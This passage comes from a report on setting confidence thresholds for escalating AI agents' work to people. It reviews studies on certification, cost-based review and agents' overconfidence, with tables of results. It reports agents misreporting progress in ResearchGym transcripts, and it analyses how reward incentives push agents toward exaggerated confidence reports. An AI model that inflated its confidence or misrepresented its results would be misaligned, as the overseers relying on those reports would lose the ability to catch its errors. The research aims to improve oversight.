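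Certification failed mainly because the models were often wrong. Average error was about 3% for data extraction, where certification was common, but between 33% and 80% on the other seven sets. Looser targets helped only somewhat. With a 40% error target, the best bound certified 28% of configurations for finding names and 13% for answering questions. The method may also account for some of the failures, because the scan starts at the strictest threshold that accepts at least 20 outputs, and even 20 outputs without an error give a Hoeffding upper bound of 27% on the error rate.

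The certificates the scan did issue were reliable. In the main run, none of the certified configurations exceeded its target on held-out outputs from the same datasets. Over five random splits of the data, one in 261 certified configurations exceeded its target under the Hoeffding bound, far fewer than the one in ten that δ allows. When Kotte tuned thresholds without a bound, they missed the target in 7.5 to 12.5% of settings. A firm that follows the procedure is therefore more likely to get no certificate than a false one.

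### Tests of complete rules

#### Choosing the cheapest threshold

A firm that knows its costs can choose the threshold that would have cost the least on past outputs, instead of setting an error target. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), most of them employees of the moderation company Zefr, did this for content moderation in *LLM Performance Predictors*. A language model judged whether a text or video broke a policy. A second, much simpler model then predicted whether that judgement was correct, using the probabilities of the possible answers, the first model's stated confidence, and whether it had called the evidence or the policy inconclusive. The researchers chose the threshold on held-out data and tested it on new cases.

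The learned score ranked judgements better than the single measures did. On the text cases, its AUROC for GPT-4o-mini was 0.93, against 0.84 for the best single measure. It escalated 148 of about 900 cases, while thresholds on the single measures escalated more than 330. Its reported cost was $38, compared with $132 to $138 for those thresholds and $127 for never escalating.

A company would spend more than the $38, however. The $127 represents 150 errors at about $0.85 each, and a review costs about 64% as much as an error, or $0.54, so the 148 reviews alone would cost $80. The paper's formula adds the costs of missed errors and reviews, but then subtracts the cost of every error a reviewer catches, so it credits each caught error twice. If each error is counted once, the published figures imply a total of roughly $120 for the learned score and over $200 for the simple thresholds. The learned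 score is still clearly the best way to choose cases for review, but in this example it saves little compared with never reviewing anything.

This is what we would expect from the cost-based rule. When a review costs 64% as much as an error, it is worth its cost only if the output has less than a 36% chance of being right, and few outputs are that likely to be wrong. On the video cases, using the learned score cost no less than using the best simple threshold for three of the nine models. The researchers also rebalanced the data so that about one in six text cases was an error, so costs on a real platform would be different.

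#### Looking for evidence before escalating

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, tested the accept, check or escalate rule with both thresholds set from labelled data. A judging model decides whether another model's answer to a factual question is correct. If the judge is confident enough, the system accepts its verdict. Otherwise the system searches the web, and the judge tries again with the top three results. If the judge is still unsure, the system sends the case to a person.

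The test covered 32 combinations of four judges, two answering models and four sets of 2,000 questions. For each combination, the researchers randomly split the questions in half 100 times, setting the thresholds on one half and measuring errors on the other. The average error rate was at or below the target in all 32.

Searching let the system accept many more verdicts. With a 20% error target, one judge's coverage on a set of real search queries rose from 7% to 82%. On harder questions that require combining facts, the same judge's coverage was 74% with search, and at most 7% when it merely reconsidered its verdict or got an empty set of results. So the gain came from new evidence rather than a second attempt. With a 5% target, however, coverage never exceeded 21% and was close to zero for most combinations.

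The guarantee in these results is a little weaker than it looks. The proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the main results come from searching many pairs for the one with the highest coverage. Badshah and colleagues also report a version that corrects for this search. An average over 100 splits can meet the target even if many single splits miss it, which matters because a firm sets its thresholds only once. Another language model labeled each answer by comparing it with a reference, so some of the labels are probably wrong.

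#### Qualifying an agent for a job

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale AI, reports the test closest to a real deployment decision. The researchers gave 16 agent systems 750 audits of patient records, asking, for example, whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system answered yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and stated its confidence. The researchers used 375 cases to choose each system's threshold and the other 375 to test it.

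Their target requires the agent and reviewers together to get at least 76% of all cases right. A system qualifies only if the lower end of the confidence interval on the test cases reaches 76%. They assumed that reviewers get 90% of escalated cases right but didn't measure this.

| System | Right without review | AUROC of stated confidence | Cases sent to review | Lower bound on final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
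| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.68 | 29.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.60 | 39.2% | 79.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.65 | 10.9% | 72.5% (fails) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.56 | 100% | 90.0% (assumed) |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are about equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more review. GLM-5.2 needs the least, and its estimated final accuracy of 76.2% is above the target, but not by enough to rule out luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, so few thresholds were available, and it met the target only when people reviewed all of its work.

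A threshold that barely meets the target on the first half of the data often fails on the second. Chatrath and colleagues therefore aimed five percentage points above the target when choosing a threshold. Over a range of targets, 95% of the resulting policies qualified on the second half with this margin, and only 46% did without it. This is good evidence for testing a threshold on data that wasn't used to choose it.

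The researchers also compared the confidence threshold with a cruder policy that sends every "indeterminate" verdict to a person and applies a threshold to the rest. The cruder policy needed slightly less review on average, 48.9% of cases against 53.0%, although they had expected it to waste reviewers' time because an indeterminate verdict can be the right answer. Indeterminate verdicts were right only 49% of the time and definite ones 76%, so the type of verdict provided information that the confidence score did not. A firm should probably use both. It could, for example, keep a separate threshold for foreign-currency invoices if B does worse on them.

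The share of cases sent to review depends heavily on the reviewers' accuracy. If they get only 80% of cases right, the average share rises from 53% to 76%, and most policies send everything. A stricter standard of success also raises the share. When the researchers also required a sound process, such as checking the necessary evidence, the average rose to 70%.

### Errors that nobody sees

Once the threshold is in use, reviewers see only the escalated matches, so the firm stops getting the labels it needs to find B's errors above the threshold. Complaints won't reveal all of these errors, because a supplier that the firm underpays will write in, but the Toronto supplier that received an extra US$400 may not.

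The remedy is to audit a random sample of accepted matches. Suppose the firm checks 50 a week, at a cost of $1,000, and investigates whenever it finds three or more errors. If the true error rate is 2%, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about 8% of weeks, or four times a year. If the rate jumps to 8%, the firm has a 77% chance of noticing in the first week. After six weeks it has 300 audited matches, enough to repeat the calculation in the first table for its current threshold.

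The sample has to be random and include matches with the highest scores. C's currency error could easily come with a confidence of 0.99, and an audit of only doubtful matches would miss it. The firm can check some groups more often than others as long as it corrects for that. For example, if it audits 1% of routine invoices and 10% of large ones, each error it finds counts as 100 among the routine invoices and 10 among the large ones. It should also allow for errors the auditors miss. If they catch 60% of errors, finding six suggests there are about ten.

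Audits and reviews together give the firm a sample of labels for all of B's work. That matters because Kotte proves that, when the work may change in any way, a system that receives feedback only on accepted outputs can't guarantee its error rate unless it accepts nothing. A monitor that also received the correct answers for escalated outputs could guarantee it.

### When the model or the work changes

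All of these guarantees depend on new work resembling the labelled records. To test what happens when it doesn't, Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, for instance moving from news text to social media posts. The thresholds missed the 10% target on 14 of 16 transfers, and adjusting them after each result did not lower that number. The monitor with full labels missed none, because it accepted outputs only when it could certify them.

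These transfers were hard, with model error rates between 40% and 84% on the new datasets, so any method would have had to escalate at least a third of the outputs. Smaller changes do less damage and are easier to correct. When Kotte split datasets by order to imitate gradual drift, fixed thresholds missed the target in 15 of 25 cases, while adjusted thresholds missed it in only one. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches after about three months. Most of the top results had changed, but the old thresholds still met their targets, presumably because the new pages were about as useful as the old ones.

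The mix of tasks can also change while the agent stays the same. Suppose that above the threshold, B is wrong on 1% of domestic matches and 8% of foreign ones. If 10% of accepted matches are foreign, the error rate is 1.7%. If the firm expands abroad and the foreign share rises to 50%, the error rate rises to 4.5%, although B is no worse at either kind. The firm can set a separate threshold for each kind, but then it needs enough labeled matches of each.

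Chatrath and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change. If only the target or the review cost changes, the firm can recalculate the threshold from its existing records. If the definition of a correct output changes, it can mark the old outputs again, provided the traces contain enough detail. If the model, its tools or the kind of work changes, it has to run the agent again and collect new results. Badshah and colleagues also require new thresholds after any change of task or model. For a firm whose supplier updates the model every few months, retesting is a recurring expense. The firm can keep a few hundred labelled invoices, add recent ones to keep the set current, and run each new version on them before switching.

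### What an average leaves out

A certified error rate of 10% applies to accepted outputs as a group, and the chance of error for a particular output may be much higher. In the first table, lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 adds 200 accepted matches, 14 of them wrong. That 7% error rate is high enough to justify a $20 review of each added match, but the 10% target still allows the lower threshold because the safer matches above 0.95 bring down the average. If reviewers catch every error, the total cost of reviews and errors for the 1,000 matches is $18,000 at a threshold of 0.90 and $16,400 at 0.95. A firm that knows its costs should therefore check the error rate near the threshold as well as the average above it.

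Averages also count all errors equally. Lonkar gives the example of reading "1,250.00" as "12,500.00", which a typical accuracy score counts no more heavily than a wrong letter in a description. He proves that for any weighted average of several quality measures, one system can score higher than another while doing worse on the measure that matters most. He proposes giving each critical item, such as the amount, the currency and the supplier's identity, its own maximum error rate and its own upper bound. If the firm wants 95% confidence in all the bounds together, each one must be stricter.

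Rare errors are the hardest to catch in a labeled sample. Suppose one accepted invoice in 1,000 sends $40,000 to the wrong account. A sample of 299 has a 74% chance of missing this kind of error entirely, so the firm could easily certify an error rate below 1% without seeing one. Yet the expected loss is $40 per invoice, twice the cost of reviewing it. For payments of that size, always requiring a person to approve the transfer is safer than any threshold the firm could set from a few hundred records.

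## What experiments show about agents' confidence in their own work

Labelled records can show a firm whether an agent's confidence scores worked on past tasks. Experiments can also show why scores go wrong, because researchers can ask a model about the same task at different moments or in different words. Most of the models in these experiments overestimated their chances of success. They varied much more in how well their scores separated good work from bad.

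### Where a confidence score comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the agent for one. For example, Agent C converts an invoice and reports 97% confidence. The firm could also use the probabilities that a language model computes for each candidate token (a word or part of a word) as it writes, such as the probability that C gave to "USD". Or it could run C ten times and count how often the answers agree. If nine runs treat "$" as US dollars, the score is 0.9, even if all nine are wrong. Finally, researchers with access to a model's internal states can train a small classifier on them to predict whether an answer will be right.

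These methods can produce very different numbers from the same model. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compares two of them on 554 placements that GPT-4.1 made in a joint task with a person, 53% of them correct. The model's stated beliefs averaged 0.55, close to its actual accuracy, while its token probabilities averaged 0.97. The stated beliefs therefore had a far lower calibration error (0.15 against 0.44), but they were no better at distinguishing wrong placements from correct ones, since the AUROC was about 0.65 for both methods.

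Early results were encouraging. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) reported that large models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions. It also examined whether a model can predict which questions it will answer correctly. But a multiple-choice question lists the possible answers, and the model finishes in one step. An agent may take hundreds of steps, and its success depends on files, tools and requirements that it may have misunderstood.

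### Estimates before, during and after coding tasks

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) extended the question to agents in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They took 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects, where a typical solution changes about 100 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted every task. These were leading models when the paper appeared in February 2026, but their developers have since released several newer generations.

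A second agent built on the same model estimated the probability of success. Before the work, it saw only the task description and the project's files. During the work, it saw the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch (the proposed code change). It could read and search the files but could not run anything. In another variant, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate. They used hidden tests to check whether each patch worked.

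| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

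The average estimates made after the work were between 34 and 55 percentage points too high. The low AUROCs were a bigger problem for anyone setting a threshold. Gemini's estimates, with an AUROC of 0.51, ranked the patches about as well as random numbers would, and GPT's, at 0.58, were only slightly better. The two-level scores in the invoice example had an AUROC of 0.72, and the firm still had to review half of all matches.

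#### Why a finished patch didn't help

The AUROC was lower after the work than before it for all three models, even though an agent that can see the finished patch has more information than one that sees only the task. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws the reviewer's attention away from what makes the task hard. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the agent gave a 45% chance of success, because the solution depended on an exact setting name that it couldn't look up. The reviewing agent gave 82% after seeing a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

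This explanation is plausible, but the difference may be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for GPT's AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it, and Claude's intervals overlap just as much. All three models' scores moved in the same direction, but that would happen one time in four even if the timing made no difference and the models were independent, which they were not fully, since they attempted the same tasks. The researchers might need nearly 2,000 tasks to establish a gap as small as GPT's, or fewer if the estimates made before and after the work are correlated.

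#### Doubts that carry no information

The agents' estimates fell as they worked. Between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through, GPT's average dropped from 67% to 47%, Gemini's from 87% to 67%, and Claude's from 58% to 17%. The estimates fell about as much on tasks that the agents went on to solve as on tasks they failed, so a firm could not take the drop as a sign that the agents had noticed their mistakes. Claude's fell slightly more on successes (46 points) than on failures (38).

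The falling estimates still made GPT look better calibrated, cutting its calibration error from 0.32 to 0.19, but its AUROC stayed at 0.53. A firm that stopped runs whenever confidence dropped below some level would have stopped successful runs almost as often as failing ones. Gemini was the exception, with an AUROC that rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but it solved only 22 tasks, too few to draw a firm conclusion.

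#### Three models can agree and be wrong

Asking several models did not get around the bias of one, and their unanimous predictions were wrong more often than right. Before the work, all three models made the same prediction (success or failure) on 87% of tasks, usually that they would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When the researchers asked them to look for bugs, the models agreed on only 44% of tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were correct.

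Favouritism towards a model's own work doesn't explain the optimism either. On a subset of 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini were both overconfident on average about each other's patches as well as their own, and only GPT rated its own higher. GPT's average confidence was 74% in its own patches and 51% in Gemini's, while Gemini's was 72% in its own and 91% in GPT's.

### Looking for bugs: a shift or new information?

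Asking reviewers to find bugs lowered the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost per patch from $0.23 to $0.52, because the reviewers took nearly twice as many steps.

In some cases the extra steps found a real fault. One failed patch for OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, had added a missing identifier to the list of fields that the software fetches. The ordinary reviewer found the one-line change sensible and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer followed the data further, saw that a later function would drop the field from the output, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

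But an instruction to look for problems can also lower a model's confidence in right and wrong answers alike. Suppose B gives 0.98 to both a right match and a wrong one. If a new prompt lowers both scores to 0.80, B's average confidence is closer to its accuracy, but the orchestrator still can't tell the two matches apart. If the prompt instead lowers the right match to 0.96 and the wrong one to 0.70, an orchestrator with a threshold of 0.95 can pay the first and escalate the second.

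Kaddour and colleagues tested for this by comparing the average fall on working and failing patches:

| Model | Fall on working patches | Fall on failing patches | *p*-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

For GPT, the prompt shifted scores almost uniformly, and a firm can do that more easily with arithmetic. Platt scaling uses labelled examples to fit an S-shaped curve that converts old scores into new ones. When Kaddour and colleagues applied it to GPT's ordinary reviews, the calibration error fell to 0.01, compared with 0.30 when GPT was prompted to look for bugs. This low error doesn't show that the scores separate good patches from bad ones. If they barely do, the best-fitting curve turns nearly all of them into something near 0.35, the overall success rate, much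 like the constant score in the invoice example. Kaddour and colleagues also don't specify whether they tested the curve on different tasks from those used to fit it, and 0.01 would be a surprisingly good result on new tasks.

Recalibration would probably lower the calibration error for Gemini and Claude too, but a rising curve keeps the patches in the same order, so it would not change the AUROC. With the bug-finding prompt, the AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini and from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude. Neither difference is statistically significant, so the evidence that the prompt adds new information is promising but not conclusive. For a $400 invoice, the extra $0.29 would be well worth paying even if the gain were half as large.

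Combining the estimates from before and after the work can improve calibration without improving ranking, and vice versa. Taking the lower of the two reduced GPT's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.32 but left its AUROC at 0.57. Taking the higher one gave an AUROC of 0.68, the best in the study, with a calibration error of 0.44. A firm with labelled records should prefer the higher estimate, since it can correct the level afterwards, but a firm that intends to use the raw number should prefer the lower one.

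### What models do when they can escalate

A model can state a sensible probability and then act inconsistently with it, so DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured behaviour. They gave eight models (including GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and two sizes of Qwen3.5) records of real decisions about hotel bookings, loans, online comments and films. In each case, the model predicted what a person had decided, then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. Each case came with a hint about how reliable the prediction was, such as a rule that had been right for 91% of similar loan applications.

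The researchers varied that accuracy to find the point at which a model escalated half the time, which is its implicit threshold. This threshold ranged from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to above 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A value above 100% comes from extending a fitted line, and means that the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if its predictions were certain to be right. Model size did not predict the threshold. GPT-5-nano, which is smaller than GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%, and the two Qwen models differed by 25 points.

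The researchers had not yet told the models what errors and reviews cost, so none of these thresholds was a mistake in itself. But a firm that tells an agent only to "escalate when unsure" would get whichever threshold the model already has. An agent with a threshold of 53% would pay an invoice that had a 60% chance of being right, accepting an expected loss of $160 to avoid a $20 review.

The researchers then removed the hint to infer the models' estimates of their own accuracy. If a model escalated 30% of cases both without a hint and with one indicating 85% accuracy, they inferred that it estimated its own accuracy at 85%. This avoids asking the model for a number, but assumes that it responds to its own estimate as it does to a stated accuracy. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini were underconfident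 in most conditions.

#### Stating the costs and training on the rule

In the next test, the prompt stated that a wrong action was four times as bad as escalating, so the best rule was to act only when confidence was above 75%. The researchers also varied how much the models reasoned before answering. The table shows how often the models' choice to act or escalate matched this rule.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
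|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Telling Qwen the costs did little unless it could also reason about them. Reasoning alone didn't help either, because Qwen became more accurate but also escalated less. Even with both, GPT-5-mini made the wrong choice in about one case in eight, although the prompt gave the accuracy and the cost ratio. An orchestrator can apply a written rule to those two numbers without error, so a firm has little reason to leave the calculation to the model.

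DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples. The model learned to take the accuracy from the hint and apply the cost rule to it step by step. It then made the right choice in at least 98% of cases on every dataset, including the film data, which it had not seen in training.

The model achieved that near-perfect score only when it was given the accuracy. Without the hint, it made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and followed the same steps. Its score fell to about 84% on the two datasets tested. Much of that remaining success came from cost ratios so extreme that the exact accuracy didn't matter. At a ratio of 50, any estimate below 98% leads to escalation. At a ratio of 4, the model was right only 48 to 68% of the time. The training had taught the model to use a probability, but it still had no good way to estimate one. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own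 Failure?* (2026) tries to train that skill directly.

### Learning from failure

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether language models become more careful about accepting a type of task after repeatedly failing at it. They offered each model nine programming jobs in a row, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure. The model could decline any job and saw the results of those it had accepted. The researchers chose the jobs so that the model could solve about half of them, and accepting every job would therefore earn nothing on average.

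Claude Sonnet 3.5 began by accepting most jobs but by the fifth was accepting about half, and its profits rose. It had not become better at telling the jobs apart, but being choosier let it make better use of the ability it already had. A uniform shift in confidence scores can therefore be valuable when the threshold is fixed and the scores already carry some information. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. All the models made roughly sensible choices given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high.

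The same paper reports two larger tests. In the first, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chances on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. All were overconfident, although most did better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the researchers found no such trend for Llama or GPT. The researchers had to switch off any reasoning mode, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate.

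The second test covered ten models, the newest being GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 499 longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified. After every tool call, the agent estimated its chance of completing the task successfully. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, then slowly on tasks they would fail, so their AUROC rose at first and later fell below its starting point. Only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, gave estimates that separated successes from failures significantly better at the end than after the first step.

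This looks like the opposite of what Kaddour and colleagues found, since Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell sharply during the work. The difference may come from how the researchers asked about confidence. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the task, while Kaddour and colleagues asked for an assessment of a partial record, with a prompt that mentioned signs of confusion. Kaddour and colleagues also used harder tasks and a different Claude model, and neither study varied these conditions one at a time. A firm should be wary of reading much into a rise or fall in confidence partway through a run, especially as *Last Step Matters* (2026) found average confidence of 77% halfway through long tasks, of which only 31% succeeded.

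#### How overconfidence looks in practice

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave agents five machine-learning research problems and asked them to beat the best existing method. The main agent, built on GPT-5, did so in one of 15 runs. The transcripts show that it announced progress before checking for any. In a run that trained simulated robots, it wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the existing method. It tended to blame poor results on settings or short training times rather than on the method itself.

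An agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 made a similar mistake. It started a training job whose log file stopped growing at 12:57 p.m. That evening it checked the file at least six times, saw that the time hadn't changed, and decided that the output was probably just delayed, but the job had crashed. The agent had the evidence it needed and explained it away, and asking it for a confidence score might not have prevented that. The researchers picked these examples from more than 35 runs and collected no confidence scores, so the transcripts illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is.

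### Models from the second half of 2026

Newer models complete far more tasks, which by itself narrows the gap between a confident forecast and the result. Several tests from autumn 2026 suggest the gap remains, but they use different tasks and measures, so they can't show how much it has shrunk.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested agents that answer questions by searching for evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. It gave nearly all its answers a confidence score between 90 and 100, which leaves few usable thresholds for deciding which answers to accept. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

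Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked models to forecast their success on command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2, a strong open-weight model from June, overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points on two benchmarks. Two small models with 9 billion parameters overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but in 32 attempts each, GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen3.5-9B never did. An orchestrator that compared sub-agents by these forecasts would have treated the two as equally reliable.

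GLM-5.2's Brier score on the easier benchmark was 0.21. Its success rate there was 72.8%, so a constant forecast of 0.728 would have scored 0.20 or better. That forecast relies on knowing the success rate in hindsight, but a firm could make nearly the same forecast from a few hundred labelled results.

#### Reviewing finished code

The largest recent test, reported in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), had ten models review finished code and give accept-or-reject verdicts instead of scores. The models included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both from September. Each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code, half of them wrong. Every wrong piece was matched with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request, so a reviewer couldn't do well just by guessing which requests were hard. Unlike the reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' study, these could write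 and run their own tests.

The ten models were right about whether code was correct 53% of the time. Seven of them, including all four Claude models, accepted 77–95% of the wrong code. The three GPT models were stricter, but they also rejected 41–58% of the correct code. For every model, the share of wrong code rejected was at most about 15 percentage points higher than the share of correct code rejected.

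Suppose a reviewer with these error rates checks 100 of B's invoice matches, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong, and a person checks everything it rejects at $20 each. At best, a strict reviewer would reject 41% of the right matches and 56% of the wrong ones. The firm would pay for about 43 human reviews and still make 4.4 wrong payments, for a total cost of about $2,600. With a lenient reviewer, the total would be about $3,300. Both totals are higher than the $2,000 it would cost to send all 100 matches to a person.

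But invoices may be easier to review than code, and the test was deliberately hard. The wrong code had already been submitted as finished, so it contained errors that its writers' own tests had missed. A reviewer would ordinarily see some obvious failures too. Suvarna and colleagues got more useful judgements by having GLM-5.2 read the records of 32 attempts at each task and pick the most promising. On one benchmark, its pick succeeded 64.6% of the time, compared with 42.0% for a random pick and 85.0% for a perfect one.

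The models could often fix errors they couldn't find on their own. When Cuadron and Gupta told them only that verification had failed, they repaired between a third and a half of their failed requests in one more round.

#### Household tasks

*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found much better discrimination in a simulated home. Eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, attempted 100 tasks such as finding and eating bread or mopping up a stain. The researchers sometimes interfered, for example by making the agent drop what it was holding. After each task, the agent reported which goals it had achieved and how confident it was in that report.

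The AUROC of those scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.86. But the scores measure something different from the coding estimates, because an agent that fails and correctly reports the failure counts as right. The tasks also varied widely in difficulty, from waving a hand to completing several chores in order, which makes ranking easier.

The models were still overconfident, and some of their errors were basic. One agent dropped its bread, saw that its hand was empty and concluded that it had eaten the bread, even though the bread was in view on the floor. Recalibration on other tasks lowered the calibration error for all eight models. Estimates made before the work did not appear to be generally better than those made afterwards. The AUROC was higher for the later estimates in five models and lower in three, so the tendency in the February study may not extend beyond the models it tested or beyond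 code.

### Hidden tests, small samples and other kinds of work

All the coding results depend on tests that the agents can't see. These tests can reject a good solution, for instance by requiring a name that the task never mentioned. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes tasks that were too strict, too vague or misleading. A separate audit in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* estimated that 15 to 24% of tasks were unsolvable.

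This weakens the results of Kaddour and colleagues, but the agents were probably still overconfident. Suppose that 30 of the 100 tasks were broken and that the tests rejected a correct patch in every one of those 30. The true success rates would then be 65% for GPT, 52% for Gemini and 57% for Claude. The agents' average estimates of 73%, 77% and 61% would still be too high, though only slightly for Claude. The real effect should be much smaller, since some of the patches rejected on broken tasks are actually wrong, and tests can also pass bad code.

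Wrong labels distort the measure of discrimination more. In the same extreme case, 30 of GPT's 65 recorded failures would really be successes, and a reviewer could rank those below the other successes only by luck. A true AUROC of 0.65 would then be measured as 0.58. The agents may therefore have judged their work somewhat better than the table suggests.

Barkan and colleagues' longer tasks have a different flaw. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) warned that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated, meaning models may have seen the problems or their solutions in training. A model that has memorized a solution may succeed, and report high confidence, for reasons that won't apply to a firm's private code.

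A hundred tasks are enough to detect a 40-point gap between forecast and result, but too few to choose between two prompts whose AUROCs differ by 0.04 or to rank three models by self-knowledge. Cuadron and Gupta's thousands of reviews give a much more precise estimate, but the projects reviewed are mostly small and all in Python.

Results from coding may also be a poor guide to other work. A coding agent can run its program and see it crash, while B may get no sign that it has matched an invoice wrongly. But invoices resemble one another far more than software projects do, so past results should be a better guide to new ones. Chatrath and colleagues' audits of patient records are closer to invoice checking, and the AUROCs there were not much better than those in the early coding results.

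Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident can also depend on the task. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiments, GPT-5-mini estimated its own accuracy at 80% on average, close to its actual accuracy of 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by 38 points on one group of loan decisions and overestimated it by 27 points on one group of online comments. A firm that used those loans to correct the model's confidence would have raised its confidence scores, making it even more overconfident about the comments.

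## Experiments on making confidence scores more reliable

Some overconfidence may come from what developers reward. Suppose B earns one point whenever the orchestrator accepts a match and nothing when the orchestrator escalates it. With a threshold of 0.95, a report of 0.96 earns the point and a report of 0.60 doesn't, whether or not the match is right. B therefore earns the most points by always reporting confidence above the threshold, whatever its actual estimate. Training makes rewarded outputs more frequent, so it would push B toward these high reports. A vendor that charges for each invoice handled without human help has the same incentive when it tunes its agent.

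Ordinary grading has a milder version of the problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure.

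### Penalties and proper scoring rules

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If *p* is the probability of being right, answering then earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is above *t*. The penalty is 9 points for *t* = 0.9 and 19 points for *t* = 0.95. The invoice costs give the same figure. Compared with escalating, paying a right match saves the firm $20 and paying a wrong one loses it $380, which is 19 times as much.

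This penalty is enough if B only has to choose between answering and escalating. But it treats estimates of 0.96 and 0.999 alike, and a firm with different thresholds for different invoices needs an accurate number. For that it can use a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the best expected score to a report equal to the true probability. The Brier score is one. If B's estimate is *p* and it reports *c*, the expected squared error is

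*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and (*c* − *p*)² is zero only at *c* = *p*, so a reward of 1 minus the squared error is highest on average when B reports its actual estimate. With an estimate of 0.60, the expected squared error is 0.24 for an honest report and 0.36 for a report of 0.95. Absolute error isn't proper, because with the same estimate it averages 0.48 for an honest report and 0.40 for a report of 1.

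If B also earns a bonus when its work is accepted, the Brier score may no longer protect the firm from exaggerated reports. B gains by raising its report from its true estimate, *p*, to the 0.95 threshold whenever the bonus exceeds (0.95 − *p*)². That takes a bonus of more than about 0.12 when *p* is 0.60, but only more than 0.0025 when *p* is 0.90. The incentive to exaggerate is therefore hardest to remove just below the threshold, where the firm most needs accurate scores.

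The Brier score also does little to encourage an agent to find out more. In the invoice example, confidence scores of 0.98 and 0.82 improve the Brier score by only 0.006 over a constant 0.90, but that difference is worth $600 per 100 invoices to the firm.

### Choosing sub-agents by their own claims

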